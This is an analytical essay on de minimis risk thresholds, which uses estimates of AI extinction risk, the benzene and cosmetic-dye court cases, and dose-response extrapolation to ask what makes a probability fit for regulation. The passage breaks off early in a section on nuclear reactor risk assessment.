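# Science-based probabilities and subjective expert estimates under a de minimis risk requirement

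## What a de minimis requirement asks of a probability

A de minimis risk is one so improbable that a decision-maker may disregard it. Regulators of food additives, workplace chemicals, waste sites and nuclear reactors have used the idea for decades, usually expressed as a number such as one in a million. Under a de minimis requirement, a risk counts in a regulatory decision only if its probability exceeds a stated threshold. This is simple to apply when someone can measure the probability. But some of the hazards that governments now debate have never happened, and for those, people first disagree about whether any estimate of the probability is good enough to compare with the threshold.

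Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is such a hazard. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put its probability by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while a quarter of the practised forecasters gave figures close to zero. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such figures guesses and hold that a government owes the people it restricts a better justification. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who turns out right. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, thinks that anyone who has to choose cannot avoid rough numbers, since doing nothing is also an option.

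The dispute is much more about whether these estimates count as evidence than about their size. The practised forecasters' median was 0.38%, which is 3,800 times one in a million. If that figure counts as evidence, the risk of extinction from AI is far above the usual de minimis thresholds, and it stays above them whether we use the forecasters' estimate or those of the more worried AI experts. If no such estimate counts, there is no probability to compare with a threshold.

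### Where the line lies

The term "de minimis" comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." In *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Whipple (1986) explains why risk regulators adopted the idea. Chemists had learned to detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, levels that were undetectable ten years earlier, and carcinogens were proving to be common, even in natural foods. Agencies that were legally required to regulate a whole class of substances but lacked the resources to do so needed a way to leave the smallest risks alone. Industry also liked a fixed line because it gave firms a target they could meet to avoid regulation.

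The thresholds differ a good deal. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) collected those that US agencies then used. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site that added less than one in a million to a heavily exposed person's lifetime cancer risk. The Food and Drug Administration used the same figure for some cancer-causing food additives. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not regulate a carcinogen if the added risk over a working life was well below one in a thousand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for prompt deaths in reactor accidents comes to one in two million per year. Under US guidance on certifying airliners, the probability of a catastrophic failure should be below one in a billion per hour of flight.

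The same risk can meet a threshold stated in one of these units and exceed a threshold stated in another. Suppose a plant gives one of its neighbours a one-in-ten-million chance of death each year. That is a fifth of the reactor goal, and it converts to about one in 90 billion per hour, roughly ninety times below the figure for airliners. But a lifetime threshold applies to the whole exposure, which the EPA and the FDA often take to be 70 years, according to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*. Over 70 years the neighbour's risk adds up to seven in a million, seven times the one-in-a-million threshold.

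Some writers have looked to nature for a less arbitrary line. The physicist Weinberg (1986), in *Science and Its Limits*, argues that people need not worry about a man-made exposure that is small compared with a natural one the human race has survived. For radiation, this gives about 20 millirems a year, the standard deviation of the natural background. He also suggests that if an accident's estimated probability is below, say, one in a billion per year, the law might treat it as an act of God and leave part of the compensation to Congress. Weinberg concedes that any such level is somewhat arbitrary. His benchmark also cannot be applied to hazards that do not occur in nature, and some natural risks, such as radon, are not small.

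The philosopher Martin Peterson made both of those objections in a 2002 article and also asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. His answer, as Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) describe it in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, is that the limit is vague. People can tell a clearly negligible risk from a clearly serious one without agreeing on where the line between them is. That seems right, and a regulator who needs a sharp number can pick one inside the vague zone, but the answer does not help with the next problem.

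### Splitting a large risk into small ones

Suppose the de minimis threshold is a lifetime risk of death of one in a million, and a new chemical gives everyone exposed to it a risk of one in two million. In a town of 10,000 exposed people, the expected number of deaths is 0.005, and the council disregards the risk. If a thousand such towns do this, ten million people are exposed and the expected number of deaths is five. The chance that nobody dies is then about 0.7%, even though every council followed the rule.

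Lundgren and Stefánsson give this argument in general form. They allow that a sensible threshold would depend on how many people bear the risk, so a probability that is negligible for a small group need not be negligible for a large one. But then whether a risk is negligible depends on which population is assessed. If each locality assesses only the risk to its own residents, the principle permits everyone to ignore a practically certain death, though its whole appeal was that it covered only risks that make no difference. If someone assesses the risk to the whole population over time, that person has to know which other chemicals people will meet and what later regulators will do about them, which no regulator knows. Lundgren and Stefánsson therefore conclude that the principle is either unacceptable or unusable.

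A risk can be split by source as well as by population. Whipple imagines drinking water containing hundreds of chemicals, none of which poses a cancer risk above one in ten million per year. If 300 of them are at that level, the total risk is three in 100,000 per year, or roughly one in 500 over 70 years. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, had the same worry that the risk people actually bear under such a rule can be far from the nominal level.

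The risk of extinction can be split by source and by time, but not by population, because everyone dies in the same event. If a hundred AI systems each had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of ending humanity, the total chance over a century would be about 1%.

The most practical reply is to set the threshold with the total risk in mind. Whipple reports that the FDA set strict criteria for this reason, and that proposals for radiation were looser because there are far fewer sources of radiation than food additives. An agency may also combine risks before comparing them with the threshold, for instance by counting everything that one factory releases. If a hundred sources equally share a ceiling of one in 10,000, each is allowed one in a million. This answers much of the objection for a settled industry, but it requires knowing how many sources there will be, and for a new technology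 that number is itself a guess.

Adler defends the principle less than his list of examples might suggest. He shows that an ideal reasoner would have no use for a cut-off. Let *A* be a policy, *O* some bad outcome such as a flooded town, and *W* the expected welfare in each case. Then

value of *A* = P(*O* given *A*) × *W*(*O*, *A*) + [1 − P(*O* given *A*)] × *W*(not *O*, *A*)

As the probability of *O* shrinks, its weight shrinks in proportion but never drops to zero. A cut-off replaces a small P with zero, which hardly matters when the loss is modest. But when the loss is eight billion lives, a probability of one in a billion still means eight expected deaths, so some writers set the threshold on expected harm rather than on probability alone. Adler concedes that real officials have limited time and that a crude rule might save enough effort to justify its errors. He adds that nobody has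 worked out how to tell good shortcuts from bad ones.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection to any rule that ignores small risks completely. Two playground paints might be alike except that one contains a chemical with a tiny chance of causing cancer. The rule would rank them as equal, but surely the paint without the chemical is better. A regulator could avoid this problem by using the threshold only to decide what to investigate, and still preferring the safer paint when the two are otherwise alike.

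Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, replied to them. The philosopher Martin Smith proposes disregarding events because they are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, also reject this proposal. Agencies have continued to use numbers, and the legal effect of a number depends on who has to produce it.

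### Who has to show what

A de minimis line can serve as a trigger for regulation, in which case the regulator may not act unless it shows that the risk is above the line. OSHA regulates workplace carcinogens this way. The line can also serve as a condition for a licence, so that an activity may go ahead only if its risk is shown to be below the line, as in the FDA's treatment of cancer-causing additives.

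Whether the de minimis line is a trigger for regulation or a condition for a licence makes no difference when the probability is well known, but it can decide the outcome when the probability is uncertain. Suppose the line is one in a million, and the best available evidence places the risk somewhere between one in a hundred million and one in 10,000. If the line is a trigger, the activity continues, because the regulator cannot show that the whole range lies above the line. If it is a licence condition, the activity has to wait, because the applicant cannot show that the whole range lies below it. Uncertainty counts against whichever side has the burden of proof, and a wider range makes that burden harder to meet.

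Exceeding the threshold need not lead directly to a ban, either. Under the US Clean Air Act, as Adler describes it, the EPA must consider tighter emission standards for an industry if the most exposed person's cancer risk is above one in a million. Other procedures weigh costs and benefits once a risk exceeds the threshold. A weak estimate is easier to defend when it leads to further review than when it leads to a ban.

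A licence condition does not always require a probability. For additives that do not cause cancer, the FDA starts from the highest dose at which animal tests found no harmful effect, and typically divides it by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. Heavy consumers' intake must stay below the resulting limit. Toxicologists describe this as giving a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and nobody converts that phrase into a number. Adler still counts it as a de minimis test, with the probability expressed in words.

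Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using extinction estimates as a trigger for restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. They question the legitimacy of such restrictions because a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If they are right that nobody can justify a figure, a developer required to show that the risk from its system is below one in a million could not do so. Scepticism about the numbers therefore favours the developer under a trigger and the regulator under a licence condition, so a legislature cannot choose between the two on that basis alone.

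The precautionary principle bears on that choice. It is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before a harm is scientifically certain. The version in Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) applies to activities that can lead to a catastrophe for human health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect.

### Frequency, theory and belief

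People who cite a probability may mean quite different things by it. One meaning is a frequency, which is counted from past cases. An insurer, for example, looks at how often drivers of a certain age in a certain city have had accidents, and expects the next such driver to be like them. The past cases used for the estimate are called the reference class, and someone has to choose them. The choice matters little for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20%. For an event that has never happened, the choice may matter enormously, or there may be no suitable class.

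A theory-based probability comes from a model of how a process works. For example, a model of a well-made die gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six, without any test rolls. Good physical theory can do the same for some natural hazards, usually with the help of data. The estimate is only as good as the theory, and there is little theory of comparable quality for the long-term behaviour of societies and new technologies.

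A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen. In the Bayesian approach, a person begins with a prior (a degree of belief held before seeing the evidence) and adjusts it by a fixed formula as evidence arrives. People who start with very different priors end up with similar probabilities if they see plenty of evidence, but when there is very little, the result depends mostly on the prior.

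The number alone does not show which kind of probability it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe two coins. Long testing has shown that one is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, but the evidence for each probability is very different. This is a problem for comparing a survey of experts with the one-in-a-million line because, as Adler points out, the agencies' numerical cut-offs for individual risk were made for frequencies.

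Expert beliefs should not simply be discarded in favour of frequencies. Price observes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to draw on, and that risk management constantly relies on imprecise figures from experts. He says these figures differ from "objective" probabilities only in degree. Calculations from data also involve more judgement than they seem to. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes control, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

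That example comes from Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and related catastrophes. They sorted the methods behind them into ten groups and rated each group on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research teams, and usefulness for policy.

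| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general premises, such as humanity's likely place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends the record of past or smaller events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Combines the probabilities of component failures | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
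| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but allows failures to depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Applies existing climate, epidemic or astronomical models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Records one person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
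| Weighted aggregation | Gives some experts more weight, for example for past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, or has them exchange reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Reads a probability from the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues were unsure of several of them, so the table is itself expert judgement. The three methods rated best overall (Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation) are all hard for a small team to carry out. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Most of the AI figures came from simple surveys, some of them filled in at conferences, where respondents could easily influence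 one another. The review dates from 2020, and researchers have tried more elaborate methods on AI since then.

The review recommended a more structured process in which experts are trained, give reasons for their estimates and can revise them. This can improve a judgement, but it is less clear whether it can turn one into evidence fit for a legal threshold. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's reply to the review, notes that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past events from which to quantify their probability.

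### Six tests

There is no settled official definition of a science-based probability. A workable one is an estimate derived from data or tested theory by a stated method that others can check. Six tests make this definition usable. They draw on the criteria of Beard and colleagues and the objections of Narayanan and Kapoor, though neither source lists them in this form. Most estimates pass some of the tests and fail others.

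1. The estimate has a basis in data or tested theory. Past events must resemble the new one closely enough to serve as a reference class, or the theory must have survived tests of its own. An expert's long experience may be such a basis, if the expert can say what the experience was of.

2. Other people can repeat the method. Repetition does not guarantee agreement, as the influenza estimates show. But because both groups multiplied the same two quantities, a reader can find the input on which they differ and argue about that.

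3. The estimate comes with a range, and the range allows for model uncertainty, the chance that the theory or calculation is itself wrong. Suppose a calculation gives one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case would be one in a thousand, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can supply the chance of its own failure, so that some guesswork always returns at this point. That is fair. A stated range at least shows how much of the answer depends on it. A single, deliberately pessimistic figure does not, and Whipple warns that such figures can push people away from an uncertain risk and towards a known one.

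4. The method, or the person who applies it, has a record of accuracy on similar questions. The hard word is "similar". Beard and colleagues note that even the best forecasters did much worse on questions more than 12 months ahead, and nobody has a record on extinctions.

5. Independent reviewers have examined the estimate. A company that seeks a licence has an interest in a low number. Researchers who entered a field because they feared its dangers may lean the other way without any dishonesty, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this of the people who make forecasts about AI.

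6. The event and the period are defined well enough for evidence to move the number. "Extinction by 2100" names both. It is much less clear what anyone could observe in the next five years that ought to double the estimate or halve it, and in the 2022 tournament few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. A regulator who acts on a figure of that sort has no way of knowing when to stop.

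## Benzene and food dyes: what courts demand of a risk estimate

In 1978 OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. OSHA had not estimated how many workers would die at 10 ppm, or how many of those deaths the lower limit would prevent. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980, and since then OSHA has had to show that a risk is significant before regulating it. In 1987, by contrast, a federal appeals court ruled that the government's risk estimates for two cosmetic dyes were irrelevant under the law, even though the estimated risks were tiny.

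### What OSHA had not estimated

By 1976 scientists had strong evidence that benzene, an ingredient of motor fuels and solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. Justice Stevens's leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) explained that the evidence of harm at 10 ppm was much weaker. OSHA's research arm had reported at least five times the expected number of leukaemias among workers at two Ohio plants, but it had wrongly put their exposures at zero to 15 ppm. OSHA later acknowledged that the study did not show that benzene causes leukaemia below 25 ppm.

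That left one study, by the Dow Chemical Company. Three of 594 Dow workers had died of leukaemia, compared with 0.2 deaths expected at ordinary death rates, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 870. But Dow's researchers did not regard the study as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals and the researchers had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures.

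OSHA did not think it needed better evidence, because it had a general policy for carcinogens. Unless industry could prove that some level was safe, OSHA assumed that every dose above zero carried some risk, and it set the limit as low as firms could feasibly go. Under that policy the size of the risk at 10 ppm did not matter, and OSHA asked for comments only on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit.

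An industry witness argued that the published studies were good enough to fit a curve, and that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, replying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely and that it therefore had to choose the most protective level.

The industry figure was larger than it sounds, because two deaths in 30,000 workers every six years is about one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. It also reflected exposures at the time, which were often well below the legal limit. In the petrochemical industry, only seven of 496 exposed employees worked at between 5 and 10 ppm. Someone who spent a whole career at 10 ppm would have faced a higher risk than the average worker in that calculation. OSHA could have accepted its opponents' number and argued that even that risk was too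 high. Stevens considered whether OSHA had meant to say this, but found no such statement in its explanation of the rule.

### Significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. Before OSHA can issue a standard, it must therefore find that workers face a significant risk and that the new rule would reduce it. Experts had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected carcinogens. Under OSHA's own reading of the Act, it could have imposed any cost that did not ruin the industry for each of them, however small the risk. Stevens thought this was far too much power, and he doubted that Congress could constitutionally grant it.

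He gave two examples to show which risks might count as significant. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

These two odds differ by a factor of a million, but the first is for one drink and the second is for repeated exposure. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years drinks about 204,000 glasses. At one in a billion per glass, the lifetime risk is about one in 5,000. That is 200 times the usual de minimis threshold of one in a million, and a fifth of the level at which Stevens thought a reasonable person might act. He meant the odds as an illustration, though, not as limits.

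Stevens wrote that OSHA has to show, with substantial evidence, that a significant risk is more likely than not. It does not have to calculate an exact probability or come close to scientific certainty. Where data are lacking, it may make assumptions that err toward overprotecting workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. He therefore rejected OSHA's warning that it would have to wait for workers to die if it had to prove the size of a risk. He also pointed out that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers whose exposure was already below the limit. The results would show whether its assumptions had been right, and it could lower the limit if they had not.

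The "more likely than not" test is awkward when scientists disagree about whether low doses do any harm at all. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a career of exposure kills one worker in 100, and a 60% chance that it kills nobody. The average risk is four in 1,000, well above Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. But on a literal reading OSHA would lose, because the risk is more likely than not to be zero. OSHA can avoid this result because it is allowed to use protective assumptions. It can adopt the more worrying theory if respectable scientists hold it, so a lot depends on which theories count as respectable.

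Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the two odds and the rules on evidence. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA must find a significant risk, but he thought a properly adopted general policy on carcinogens might supply part of that finding. Justice Rehnquist agreed only with the result. Justice Marshall wrote for the four dissenters that the plurality had ignored the plain meaning of the Act. Chief Justice Burger, who had joined Stevens, added that OSHA may leave de minimis risks alone. He also admitted that it was hard to say precisely how far the agency must quantify a risk.

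### The estimate behind the 1987 limit

OSHA quickly changed its practice after the benzene decision. It had previously regulated arsenic without estimating the risk at low exposures, as OSHA (1983) acknowledged. When it returned to arsenic, it carried out a quantitative risk assessment.

For benzene the process took until 1987, when OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. The Supreme Court had rejected the same limit seven years before, but this time OSHA had a numerical risk estimate to support it. OSHA predicted 10 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed at 1 ppm, according to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016). A former safety director of the United Auto Workers who took part in the 1987 proceedings wrote that article for The Synergist, an industrial hygienists' magazine. The figure is consistent with a later rule on chromium,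 in which OSHA (2006) estimated 10 to 45 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years at the new limit and noted that this range overlapped its estimates for benzene and cadmium at their current limits.

The stricter limit of 1 ppm still leaves a risk of 10 in 1,000, which is ten times Stevens's example of a risk that a reasonable person might act on. If risk is proportional to exposure, the old limit would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000. The risk estimate gave OSHA the right to regulate benzene, but OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility. The benzene case had left open whether OSHA must weigh a standard's costs against its benefits. In its 1981 cotton dust decision, the US Supreme Court ruled that OSHA does not have to do so once it has found a significant risk, but that it can go only as far as is feasible.

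The delay probably caused deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* combined data on how many people worked with benzene with the results of three leukaemia studies. It estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom. Much of the difficulty in narrowing such ranges comes from how analysts estimate the effect of low doses.

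### From high doses to low ones

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, divides a risk assessment into four steps. Analysts establish that a substance can cause a disease, work out how the risk changes with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people actually receive, and combine these into a statement of the risk. The second step usually causes the most trouble, because the doses regulators care about are too low to study directly. A laboratory would need about three million animals to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra tumour from a risk of one in a million. Toxicologists therefore give very high doses to a few dozen or a few hundred animals, and epidemiologists study workers from the years when factories were much dirtier. They then fit a dose-response curve, a formula that links the dose to the probability of disease, and extrapolate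 from it to the low doses.

The estimated risk from benzene depends heavily on the dose-response curve. In *Benzene and leukemia*, Rinsky, Smith and colleagues (1987) used old air samples to reconstruct each worker's exposure in ppm-years, where 10 ppm for 40 years is 400 ppm-years. Workers with less than 40 ppm-years died of leukaemia 1.09 times as often as expected. The ratio was 3.22 for those with 40 to 199 ppm-years, 11.86 for those with 200 to 399, and 66.37 for those with 400 or more.

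As a simplified example, take the workers with 200 to 399 ppm-years and suppose that all of them had 300. Suppose also that 7 in 1,000 people without any exposure die of leukaemia. The extra risk at 300 ppm-years is then

(11.86 − 1) × 0.007 = 0.076, or 76 in 1,000.

Now let *d* be the exposure, in ppm-years, of some other worker. Three simple curves all agree with the figure at 300:

- proportional to dose: extra risk = 0.076 × (*d*/300)
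- exponential: extra risk = 0.007 × (e^(0.00824*d*) − 1)
- proportional to the square of the dose: extra risk = 0.076 × (*d*/300)²

| Exposure over 40 years | Proportional | Exponential | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 ppm (300 ppm-years) | 76 in 1,000 | 76 in 1,000 | 76 in 1,000 |
| 1 ppm (40 ppm-years) | 10 in 1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 ppm (0.4 ppm-years) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 7.4 million |

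At 1 ppm the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, but all three are above one in 1,000, so OSHA could have found a significant risk using any of these curves. At 0.01 ppm the highest estimate is 750 times the lowest. The proportional curve gives a risk 100 times the one-in-a-million threshold, while the square curve gives one well below it. If benzene has no effect below some dose, and that dose is above 40 ppm-years, the risk is zero in both of the lower rows. A regulator can often determine whether a risk exceeds one in 1,000 without extrapolating far from the data, but at one in a million the answer may depend almost entirely on which curve is used.

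The proportional curve gives the same 10 in 1,000 at 1 ppm as OSHA's analysis, but the match is partly luck. If the example had started from the workers with 40 to 199 ppm-years and assumed they all had 120, the same method would have given 5 in 1,000.

More careful fitting does not remove the problem, because there are so few deaths to fit. Among all the workers, Rinsky and colleagues found 3.37 times the expected leukaemia deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.41. An interval that wide implies about nine deaths in total, or roughly two per exposure level. The ratio of 1.09 among the least exposed workers looks closer to the two lower curves, but one death more or less would change that.

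Regulators often deal with this kind of uncertainty by using an upper bound, the highest risk still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. A common way to obtain one is the linearised multistage model, which is based on the idea that a cell must go through several changes before it becomes cancerous. The probability of cancer at dose *d* is

P(*d*) = 1 − exp[−(q₀ + q₁*d* + q₂*d*² + …)]

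where none of the q's can be negative. At very low doses the squared and higher terms hardly matter, so the extra risk is roughly q₁ × *d*. The analyst then replaces the best estimate of q₁ with the highest value that the data allow at 95% confidence. As a result the curve is a straight line at low doses, even if the best estimate of q₁ is zero. The true risk may be much lower than the calculated one.

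An upper bound of this kind covers only the uncertainty from small numbers. In the benzene study, using the top of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate would slightly more than double the extra risk, whereas at 0.01 ppm the choice of curve changed that risk 750-fold. A straight line is a protective choice among the three curves above, but the confidence limit does not show whether the straight line is right.

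Such estimates are also hard to check afterwards. *Leukemia risk assessment of exposure to low-levels of benzene* applied the multistage model to 98 workers and calculated extra risks of between 4.3 and 5.5 in 10,000, hundreds of times the one-in-a-million threshold. If those figures are right, the expected number of extra leukaemias among the 98 is about 0.05, so even if none of them developed leukaemia, that would be almost no evidence for or against the model.

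Larger bodies of evidence can still indicate the general shape of the curve. *Exposure to benzene at work and the risk of leukemia*, which pooled earlier studies, found a raised risk even in workers it classed as having low exposure. This supports the assumption OSHA made in 1978. *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality* found that a decade of exposure at 1 ppm modestly raises the leukaemia death rate, and that the effect fades in the years after exposure. A model that adds up exposure over a whole career and assumes the effect never fades may therefore exaggerate the risk.

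### Two dyes with a very small risk

The Delaney Clause for colour additives, which Congress wrote in 1960, forbids the FDA to approve any colour that it has found to "induce cancer in man or animal". In 1986 the FDA approved two such colours, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics. It accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. But a panel of government scientists had calculated that the lifetime risk to people was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA called these risks so trivial as to be effectively no risk, and claimed inherent authority to disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million.

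The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Judge Williams (1987) assumed for the purposes of the case that the estimates were accurate, and agreed that the risks were trivial. He cited an industry calculation that eating one peanut containing the most natural mould poison the FDA allows every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The red dye, the riskier of the two, carried a ninth of that risk. Even if all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced the worst-case risk, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange dye most likely none.

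Williams ruled against the FDA because of how Congress had written the law. For dangers other than cancer, the statute told the agency to consider how much of a colour people would be exposed to and whether that amount was safe. The cancer provision left this out and said that once the FDA finds that a colour causes cancer in animals, the colour "shall be deemed unsafe". Arthur Flemming, then health secretary, had told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and he promised to ask for more discretion if science ever found a way. A House committee rejected a proposal from witnesses to let scientists approve minute amounts. Williams thought the strict rule made some sense for colour additives, which Congress seems to have believed people could do without.

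The government argued that Congress in 1960 had rejected an exception for doses that cause no cancer at all, whereas the FDA now had estimates of risks that were real but negligible. Williams accepted the distinction but thought it hurt the FDA's case, because if Congress would not allow an exception for doses that might be harmless, it could hardly have meant to allow one for doses that carry some risk.

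He also saw that the FDA could not use one of the usual arguments for a de minimis rule, that it saves officials' time. The agency had needed animal tests and a full risk assessment to show that the risks were trivial, which was more work than banning the dyes. A de minimis rule saves effort only if the agency can recognise a negligible risk before doing the detailed calculation.

Williams himself pointed out that the decision could make the public less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk could switch to one that does not cause cancer but carries a one-in-10-million risk of some other fatal harm. He reached his conclusion "with some reluctance" and suggested that the FDA ask Congress to change the law.

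The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government had also lost, but it opposed the request in the Department of Justice's brief in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*. Government lawyers later took a similarly strict view of drugs given to farm animals, advising in the *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995) that the FDA could not declare meat to have "no residue" of a carcinogen when a test had found some, even at a level below what the agency considered a significant risk. Under the clause, the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines in January 2025 because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

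### What judges check

Neither court had to decide whether a particular probability was sound, because OSHA had not produced one for benzene and Williams took the FDA's figures as given. When judges do review a risk estimate, they ask whether the agency's evidence supports its finding and whether the agency gave reasons for its choices. They do not redo the calculation. Stevens stressed that the Court was making no factual findings of its own, and Burger added that whether a given risk is significant is a policy decision for the agency.

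This leaves room for expert judgement. Stevens mentioned expert testimony as one possible basis for a finding, and did not limit the evidence to epidemiology or animal tests. But he did not accept testimony that a substance probably causes cancer as enough on its own, because the risk at the actual exposure could still be large or trivial. An agency that relies on experts has to get from them some idea of the size of the risk and explain why it believes them.

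Opponents can then challenge the explanation by pointing out that the exposure records were wrong, as they were for the Ohio plants, that the workers had handled other chemicals, or that a different curve fits just as well. OSHA's 1978 policy was hard to challenge in this way because evidence that the risk at 10 ppm was small would not have changed the result. OSHA's chromium rule was much easier to contest because it gave a range of deaths per 1,000 workers and compared this with death rates in various industries and with the estimates behind earlier rules.

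In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision, which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, including phrases such as "significant risk" and "induce cancer". The FDA lost the dye case even under *Chevron*, because Williams thought that Congress had been clear. Courts still defer to agencies on facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on technical questions and predictions. An agency now has less freedom to decide how much risk a law allows, but courts should still respect a well-supported estimate of the risk itself.

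OSHA still uses the test from the benzene case. In July 2025 it proposed loosening some of its respirator rules for benzene workers, and OSHA's *Benzene* proposal cites both the 1980 plurality and the significant risk the agency found in 1987. OSHA had published no further notice on the proposal by July 23, 2026, according to AIHA (2026), the industrial hygienists' association. The exposure limit is still 1 ppm.

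## Nuclear reactors: accident rates built up from component failures

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage if the reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling and containment building then failed too. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, put the chance of this at about one in a million per reactor per year. It got the figure from a poll of experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

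That estimate came from informal elicitation, and a sceptic had no way to check it. In 1975 a team of engineers published an estimate that they had calculated from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. US regulators have used such calculations ever since, although in 1979 they withdrew their support for the engineers' overall estimate.

### Multiplying along a path

Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. Even after a reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat, and the fuel melts if nothing carries that heat away. Analysts therefore mainly try to estimate how often the cooling would fail badly enough to cause core damage, meaning severe overheating and usually some melting of the fuel.

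Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches according to whether each safety system works. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which runs backwards from the system's failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused it. They take the failure rates of the parts from test and repair records. They then multiply the probabilities along each path of the event tree and add up the results for all the paths that end in core damage.

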